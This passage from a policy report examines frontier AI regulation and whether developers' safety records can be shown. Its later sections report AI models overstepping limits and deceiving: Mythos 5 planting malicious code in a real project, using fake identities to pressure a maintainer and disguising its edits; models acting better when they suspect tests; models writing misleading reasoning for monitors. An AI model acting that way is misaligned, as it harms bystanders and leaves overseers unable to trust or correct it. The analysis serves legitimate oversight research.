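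Neither Ball's proposal nor Ohio's bill requires a developer to earn protection through a period of safe operation. A developer certified for the first time last week would get the same protection as one that had passed ten annual audits and reported every problem it found. VPP, despite its faults, looks at a site's record before giving it Star status. Without such a requirement, a certificate shows only that a developer met the standard when it was assessed.

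This matters more for AI because the product changes so quickly. A certifier might examine a model in January, and the developer might update it a dozen times before someone is hurt in June. The March 2025 version of California's bill required certifiers to say which updates would need a new certificate. Ohio's bill requires companies to tell their IVO about new risks, including those from modifying a model after verification. Both approaches depend on the developer recognising that a change is important.

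Unlike OSHA's concession, protection from lawsuits also removes one of the few sources of evidence about a developer that the developer does not control, because lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents. Ball points out that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts seldom establish the facts. But the possibility of a trial gives managers a reason to fix a problem before a plaintiff's lawyer finds it.

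A legislature could tie legal protection to a developer's record. New entrants could start under California's rule, which treats an audit only as evidence, and gain a presumption of due care after several years of audits and honest incident reports. This would be earned autonomy in the proper sense, but it would offer developers very little in their first years, when certifiers most need clients.

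## What AI laws and bills now offer compliant developers

The main AI laws and federal bills mostly base oversight on a developer's size or the risk its models pose. They seldom count a good safety record in a developer's favour, though a bad one can count against it. The European Union comes closest to rewarding good conduct, but a company gets most of the benefit by signing a document.

### The EU's code of practice

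The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Companies that sign it commit to adopting a safety framework and sharing it with the European Commission's AI Office.

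Signing the code makes it easier to prove compliance with the Act, which lets a company rely on the code until European standards bodies produce a formal standard. But under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. A company that does not sign has to prove compliance some other way, and the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with those in the code.

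Signatories can also expect lighter supervision. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said it would focus on whether they were following the code. It warned companies that had not signed to expect more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about how they complied.

The Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, but does not set a fixed discount. Signing the code does not lower the maximum fine, which is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

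By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's power to fine these companies began on 2 August 2026. It is too early to say how much signing will help a company in a fining decision.

A company with no record gets these benefits on the same terms as one that has kept its commitments for years. OSHA's Cooperative Compliance Program of 1997 similarly offered fewer inspections to employers who promised to improve. But the Commission gives up much less than OSHA offered to. It keeps all its powers to demand documents and test models, and a signatory that breaks its promises gives the AI Office a clear reason to use them.

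### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, extends trust to all the AI companies it covers from the start, whereas an earned autonomy program would require them to earn it first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the means to check their claims.

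The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes more duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

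A large developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation was. The law provides no reduction for a clean history and no higher maximum for repeat offenders.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor and legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fine rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, but a good record still doesn't reduce a developer's duties.

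Illinois passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. Its main addition is a requirement for independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. An audit can catch a company that ignores its own published framework. Reading the framework alone would not reveal this. But if the framework is weak, a company can follow it and still be unsafe. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes this objection to all the existing laws, pointing out that none of them requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks.

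### Voluntary reviews and unwritten approvals

The Trump administration has moved faster than Congress. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to ArcaMax. ARI reports that later that month the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

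Both companies had already published safety frameworks and signed the EU's code. This may have earned them credit with officials, but it did not spare the models in question. The government was deciding about specific products, and the FDA's experience with medical software suggests that this approach is sensible for a new and powerful model.

An unwritten scheme gives developers no way to know what would earn them quicker approval. Officials could favour a company because it tests carefully or because they like its chief executive, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. The FAA created a similar problem when it took back some of Boeing's powers without setting criteria for their return. ARI wants a clearly defined procedure for pausing or restricting a model, with penalties that do not depend on "political whims".

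The White House then added a written but still voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to create robust internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text allows that these steps might later become law.

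It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed some with a White House task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

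The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Only the companies make commitments, and they are promised no lighter oversight in exchange. That is unsurprising, because little existing federal oversight is compulsory. The companies' reward is presumably political, since visible self-policing may weaken the case for stricter laws. If the audits are thorough, they could also give a future regulator some of the evidence it would need to judge a company's record, but the companies choose their own auditors.

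### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The most developed federal bill began as the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override all three state laws on frontier developers. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the provision.

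In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and groups them by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
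| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed IVO to assess whether its safety practices are adequate |

The top tier would contain roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

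The yearly audit checks whether a company did what its framework promised, while the IVO's assessment judges whether those promises are enough. Suppose a company promises to test once a year whether its models can help someone make a biological weapon. It passes the audit if it runs that test, even if it released six new models between tests. An IVO would have to decide whether testing once a year is enough. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the audit to checking that a student has answered the essay question, and the assessment to judging the argument.

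IVOs would judge adequacy by a loose standard. Under the July bill, they would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If an IVO measured both in dollars, a model with expected benefits of $50 billion could pass despite a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree about the expected benefits or the expected loss.

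The IVO sends its report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company cannot ask for changes before the government sees it. The company then has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send the Under Secretary a summary with the IVO's opinion and publish a redacted version of the report.

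The IVO decides how often to report based on how severe the risks are and how fast they are changing, but it must report at least every six months, however good a company's earlier reports were. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report it within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or a major change to a model.

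This is close to how the NRC treats nuclear plants, but the bill has no published table like the NRC's, so an official could respond firmly to one company's bad report and mildly to another's.

The bill leaves a little room to relax one requirement for a trusted company. Developers in the upper two tiers must send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the Under Secretary accepts. The Under Secretary could agree to a longer interval for a company with a good record. But the bill doesn't mention a company's record or give any other criteria for this decision, so the company would be earning autonomy through a private arrangement. Reporting is also a poor requirement to relax, because outsiders know least about internal models.

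### Penalties, immunity and emergency orders

A company that breaks the July bill's main rules could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A year-long violation could therefore cost up to $365 million, which would matter even to a very large developer. The bill does not set a lower maximum for companies with clean records.

The immunity provision protects the certifiers (IVOs), not the developers they assess. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The largest companies would have to hire an IVO, so Congress need not offer them the protection from lawsuits that Ohio's bill does. The immunity would instead reward IVOs for taking on risky work.

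With lawsuits mostly gone, an IVO could still lose its license. The Under Secretary must revoke it if the models the IVO verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to put awkward findings in writing. It may also lead them to recommend every precaution they can think of, which would make it harder for officials to see which ones matter.

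The July bill's emergency powers apply in all three tiers. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and normally covers modified versions of the model. An IVO that discovers such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

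The Secretary can limit an order to certain users, uses or means of access instead of shutting a model down completely, and the order must state the conditions for lifting it. This makes the threat of an order more believable than a threat by the FAA to revoke Boeing's whole delegation. For example, a government that relied on a model could restrict the public's access and keep its own.

The bill's thresholds leave gaps. King points out that a company counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a research company that spent far more than $10 billion but sold little would escape the IVO. He also objects that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

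ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July version for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public could report safety incidents confidentially, but an employee who knew that a company was misleading its auditors might have no incident to report.

### The revised bill and its rivals

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The most important known change is that the bill would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have overridden new state rules on auditing, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The revised bill still relies on IVOs and gives the government power to block dangerous models.

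That change may have lost Trahan some Republican support. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists two Republican sponsors of the July bill besides Obernolte. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version by early December, although Trahan was still talking to him.

Two rival proposals appeared at about the same time: the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three proposals.

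| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Before release | The government can block a dangerous model | A company needs approval | A model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Binding federal safety standards | None | Part of a licensing system | Yes |
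| Republican backing | Obernolte not formally on board | None | One Republican |

The FRONTIER Act is the closest of the three to firm-level review, because an IVO judges a company's framework, governance and handling of risks. The MONITOR Act provides for product-level review. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law, which would at least replace private requests with a formal process.

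The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. But apart from emergency powers, most of the draft would take 18 months to take effect, and by then a developer might have released several generations of models.

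Permanent evaluators would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors and could learn more about a company than a visiting auditor could. What they learned could one day support lighter treatment for a company that deserved it. It could also let the government act sooner against one that did not, which seems to be the aim of the draft's sponsors.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Safety advocates widely criticised the bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is one journalist's judgement, but it illustrates a problem for any regime based on trust. Even a company with a reputation for caution has commercial reasons to prefer rules that leave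 more decisions to it.

None of these federal proposals was law as of early December 2026. Any bill not passed before the current session ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in a Congress controlled by Democrats. For now, American developers have binding publishing and reporting duties under state law, and federal arrangements that are nominally voluntary.

### Tiers by size and tiers by record

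The FRONTIER Act gives small developers lighter duties than other companies, but they do not earn this treatment as they would under an earned autonomy program. They get it because legislators think they are less likely to build something very dangerous, or because legislators do not want to burden them with expensive audits.

Three hypothetical companies have each trained a model above the computing threshold. Alder has $9 billion in revenue over three years and $15 billion in AI spending, and it has reported every problem promptly. Birch is the same size but concealed two serious incidents. Cedar is new, with $40 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending, and its model is as capable as the other two.

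Under the July bill, Alder and Birch would both need an IVO assessment at least every six months. Officials could fine Birch and order extra assessments, but Alder could do nothing to get fewer. Cedar's revenue is below the $50 million that would make it a large developer, so it would not need an IVO, a yearly audit or a published safety framework.

A system based on track record would rank them differently. Alder would get the lightest oversight and Birch the heaviest. Cedar would start under full oversight because it had no record yet.

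Size has some practical advantages as a test. An official can check revenue and spending from a company's accounts, whereas EPA never found a reliable way to tell which applicants were good performers. Companies don't apply for a size tier, so they can't self-select into one or reach a lower one by hiring people to write a better application. But a company gains nothing by becoming safer. It can reduce its duties only by staying small or by arranging its business to look small, which is why the bill counts a company together with its affiliates.

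A company's size is a rough guide to how much harm it could do, and its record is a rough guide to how likely it is to do it. The FDA planned to use both in its precertification program. Congress could likewise add a record test to the FRONTIER Act, for example by letting a very large developer with several years of good reports move from six-monthly to yearly assessments. But only the five or so companies that legislators had singled out for the closest oversight would be eligible.

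## Whether a frontier developer's safety practice can be demonstrated

A frontier developer can show that it tests its models, lets outsiders examine them and sometimes gives up a release for safety reasons, but it cannot yet show that its next model will behave as well as its last one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned behaviour in its new model, Claude Mythos 5, to be very low, but seven weeks later the model tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project.

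A developer could offer a regulator four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it measures | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | What the developer says it will do | The developer |
| Model tests | How one model behaves in situations the testers chose | Mostly the developer, sometimes a government institute or another outsider |
| Audits and ratings | Whether the developer keeps its promises, or how it compares with rivals | Outsiders, who often depend on what the developer discloses |
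| Conduct under pressure | What managers do when safety is expensive or embarrassing | The company, its staff, journalists and investigators |

### Promises and how well companies keep them

A safety framework is the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest for a developer to change. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its framework's central promise that it would not train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures for them.

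There is a real argument for both changes, since a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. But a regulator most needs companies to keep their promises when they face competition. A regulator that had granted trusted status based on the earlier texts would have had to reconsider that decision.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed rubric and public information to score 16 companies on their promises to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of them scored zero.

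A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep details of its security private. So the scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. They also don't show whether companies that keep more of their promises build safer models, and 16 companies would be too few to settle that.

### How model tests can mislead

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 extensively before releasing it. The company's *System Card* (2026), published on 9 June, reports that the model was roughly comparable in behaviour to an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and better aligned than other developers' models. (An aligned model reliably acts as its developer intends, including by respecting limits.) Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to finish a task.

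The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, later compared the two models on a narrower question and got a very different result. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has to solve a cybersecurity puzzle with a stated target. The researchers counted how often each model went beyond that target and tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved third party, such as a volunteer who maintains free software. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why the models stopped when they did.

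| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
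| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory before it finished, so its true rate may be higher. Even so, two models that looked alike in June differed widely on this test. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, but it has since added one.

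The table also shows why one model's results may not hold for the next. The rates for OpenAI's three models rose from 0 to 7 to 32 percent. A regulator that had excused OpenAI from further testing because of GPT-5.5's perfect score would have missed the change. It would also have misread the score, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it hit practical obstacles, which a more capable successor can get past.

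Models' ability to recognise tests makes test results harder to interpret. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may behave worse than it would in reality, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. This may have inflated GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent, as it stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. A model that realises someone is checking its alignment may instead behave better than usual.

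The second effect could be large. Suppose two models both misbehave in 30 percent of tasks when they don't suspect an alignment test, and never when they do. If the older model suspects a test in 2 percent of runs, testers will record misbehaviour in about 29 percent. If the newer model suspects one in 90 percent of runs, they will record 3 percent. The newer model will look about ten times safer, even though both misbehave in 30 percent of tasks in ordinary use, where neither suspects a test.

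Anthropic's newer models may have behaved better in AISI's scenarios because they recognized them as tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Claude models attacked far less and raised that possibility much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models were better aligned or just better at spotting the test.

Anthropic is more confident that training helped. It found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept separate from that training. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out AISI's explanation, and the two explanations could both be true. In Anthropic's own simulation of a similar attack, its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent or less in AISI's scenarios. The tests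 differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but a regulator's impression would depend heavily on which one it saw.

Some behaviour also takes longer to appear than a test lasts. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, a 24-hour alignment review before its staff used it widely. The most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, while the company was monitoring internal use. The institute concludes that regulators and developers should rely more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

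### What outside ratings and audits add

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the summer 2025 edition, outside experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, using public material and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of very advanced AI.

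A year later, the company with the best grade had the model with the worst result in AISI's scenarios. One case can't show that the ratings are useless, and the index mostly graded company practices, not the behavior of particular models. But a regulator deciding whether to skip tests of a new model needs evidence about that model, which a company's grade does not provide. FDA's appraisals didn't provide such evidence for medical software either.

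An investigation with full access can go much deeper than a rating. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that METR, an independent evaluation group, would examine four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are free to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. An auditor would need this sort of access to find something the company had missed, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily and only after the incidents.

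Outsiders can also fail to anticipate a problem. AISI contributed to the alignment testing that Anthropic published in June, but was still surprised in July by how far Mythos 5 went. New laws requiring audits will not fix this by themselves, because auditors can only apply tests that exist.

Qualified examiners are also scarce. In a November 2026 report, Ziosi, Singer and their co-authors concluded that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and assess companies. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who served as an adviser and had earlier proposed private certifiers for AI, has joined OpenAI. Neither move is improper, but they illustrate how hard it would be for a regulator to staff an audit with experts who have no past or likely future connection to the companies.

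### OpenAI gives up a release

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at completing tasks without human help. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, and the company confirmed it the same day.

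Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception in testing. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). So the tests exposed faults in the kind of unsupervised work OpenAI had hoped to improve.

OpenAI's decision is better evidence than a framework because the company had to give something up to make it. A company that didn't care about its own tests would probably have released the model or delayed it quietly. The decision suggests that OpenAI's safety staff can detect at least some problems and that its managers will sometimes listen to them.

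It is harder to judge how strict OpenAI's release standard is. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which describes tests of the previous model before its public release earlier in September. In those tests, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Releasing it may have been reasonable, because AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks in the public version, and GPT-6.1 may have been much worse. But an outsider would need to see the pass mark, and the scores of the models that passed, to know whether OpenAI is strict or GPT-6.1 was unusually bad.

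### Mythos 5 attacks a real project

In late July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity puzzle 122 times across seven models. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, as it usually did when measuring a model's maximum capabilities. In 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

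AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case. Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to an open-source project, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same puzzle, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

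AISI's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI published its account a week later and admitted several mistakes. It had no system for watching the test as it ran, some prompts wrongly implied that the puzzle had no legitimate solution, and it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone.

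The later experiments make it hard to blame the test alone. Models on long tasks work from a summary of what they have already done, and Järviniemi and colleagues edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After making up to 16 such edits, they resumed the task in a simulation, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they stopped and asked the model directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person, so a developer that relied on questioning its model would have been wrongly reassured.

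The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in something like motivated reasoning. For example, it concluded that the project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

Anthropic's conduct afterwards is mixed evidence, but mostly to its credit. It had already searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July. That search missed some records, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. It also withdrew its first explanation, that the incidents were closer to operational failures because the models believed their targets were simulated. On 23 October the company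 and AISI (2026) published separate analyses of the AISI incident after exchanging findings.

In one of the incidents Anthropic found, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. This happened in the kind of test that Anthropic regularly runs before a release, so Anthropic probably already had the evidence when it published its reassuring assessment in June. It acknowledges that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It also found that one of its new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed this attack because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

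Anthropic demonstrated that it will investigate a failure, correct itself and let others examine it. That is very useful to a regulator, which depends on companies to report what they find. But it is evidence of how the company handles known problems, and the regulator would also have to worry about problems nobody has noticed.

AISI responded by pausing its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its evaluations, and it resumed most testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A regulator that relies on one outside tester could lose much of its independent evidence for two months during a pause like this.

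### Warnings from staff

Employees can see things that tests and auditors miss. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People who resign know the company well and have less to lose by speaking, but they are also self-selected, since satisfied employees seldom speak publicly about why they stay.

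*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November 2026, gives a broader account based on more than two dozen sources. They said the companies had struggled in internal tests to control unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

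OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The replies have some substance, since OpenAI had already cancelled a launch and an auditor could check Anthropic's claim about the delay. But they don't answer the main complaint, which is about what executives will do when the cost is much larger. Anonymous sources can't settle that either, and journalists tend to hear more from worried employees than from satisfied ones. A confidential survey of all safety staff, run by an outsider, would be better evidence than the replies or the anonymous accounts. A staff survey did reveal undue pressure at Boeing.

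In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed that it has yet to release its strongest models. If that is right, a record based on public releases is already out of date when a regulator reads it. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. AISI relied heavily on written reasoning to understand what Mythos 5 had done, so an investigation of a later incident might find much less.

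### How little a clean record proves

A developer might argue that its models have never caused a catastrophe. Suppose it has released ten major models without one, that every release carries the same risk *p*, and that the releases are independent. The chance of ten clean releases in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest risk that is still compatible with this record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes the chance 5 percent:

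(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten releases without disaster therefore can't rule out a risk of about 26 percent per release. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. There may be other good reasons to think the true risk is far lower, but the record itself is very weak evidence of that. To bring the limit down to 1 percent, the developer would need about 300 releases without disaster, which would take 30 years at ten a year.

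The record also does little to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. A company whose releases each carry a 1 percent risk has a 90 percent chance of ten clean releases, while one with a 10 percent risk still has a 35 percent chance. After ten clean releases, a regulator that initially thought the two equally likely would be only 72 percent sure that it was dealing with the safer company. Pooling the records of five such companies would lower the limit to about 6 percent, but that figure would describe the industry and would not help the regulator choose which company to trust.

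The calculation favors the developer because it assumes the risk stays the same. If each model is more capable than the last, the early releases are weaker evidence about the next one.

Smaller failures are more informative because there are more of them. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. If the runs were independent, that would suggest a true rate between about 10 and 35 percent under those conditions. The uncertainty is wider because some agents used accounts that others had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent. A regulator could still use such figures to compare models or to notice when failures become more frequent. But AI developers have no counterpart to the NRC's risk estimates, so they have no tested way to work out how much an attempted attack on a software project raises the chance of a catastrophe.

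## Whether a trusted-developer tier would suit frontier AI

A trusted-developer tier would suit frontier AI only in a narrow form. A regulator could let a company with a good record release minor updates based on the company's own tests, but it should still examine every model with new capabilities, whoever built it. Most arguments for a broader tier actually support regulating companies instead of models, or cutting needless work for everyone, and neither requires the regulator to trust one company more than another.

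### What a tier could offer a regulator

Regulators are short of experts. An early federal draft implied funding of about $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing office. Fatima Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, in a commentary on OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, argues that running tests is fairly cheap. It would be harder to fund secure computers for classified work and to hire specialists, whom AI companies can pay more.

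OpenAI's blueprint would make this shortage more dangerous, because it would let a company release a model without penalty if the office missed its deadline. Suppose the office can do 20 thorough evaluations a year, and five companies each release two major models and ten updates. If it takes the 60 releases in order of arrival, it will examine a third of them and miss six or seven of the ten major models. If it leaves the updates to the companies, it can examine every major model and still check ten updates.

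But that saving comes from sorting releases, which the office could do while treating all five companies alike. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes such a rule, under which a developer would publish a new system card only when a model was materially more capable than its earlier ones in some area of severe risk, or had materially weaker safeguards. The regulator would need a company's record only to decide whether to trust its judgment that a change is minor. Schuett and colleagues instead respond to the shortage of experts by urging governments to build capacity quickly, and a tier could become an excuse not to.

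Frequent releases also make it hard to say what the regulator should review. This is a central argument of *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper. Developers can create a new system by training an existing model further, combining several models or connecting one to other software. A law that required full disclosure after every small change would be unworkable, but a law with a higher bar could miss important changes. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the much larger o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months, although it probably fell below the computing thresholds that lawmakers usually propose.

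Entity-based regulation avoids the problem by applying to the company. In the paper's sample wording, a law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. The company might have to report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, and disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious new risk, whether or not the result counts as a new model.

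This approach would cover dangers that tests of a single model miss. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent this. Or it might have one model that is a highly capable agent but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker model that knows about them. Both could pass their own tests, but the company could still create a serious risk by using them together.

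Ball and Ramakrishnan make a good case for firm-level review, but they don't propose easing it for good companies. They leave open how strict it should be, from disclosure rules to the constant inspection that nuclear plants get. They also admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models built by companies behind the frontier.

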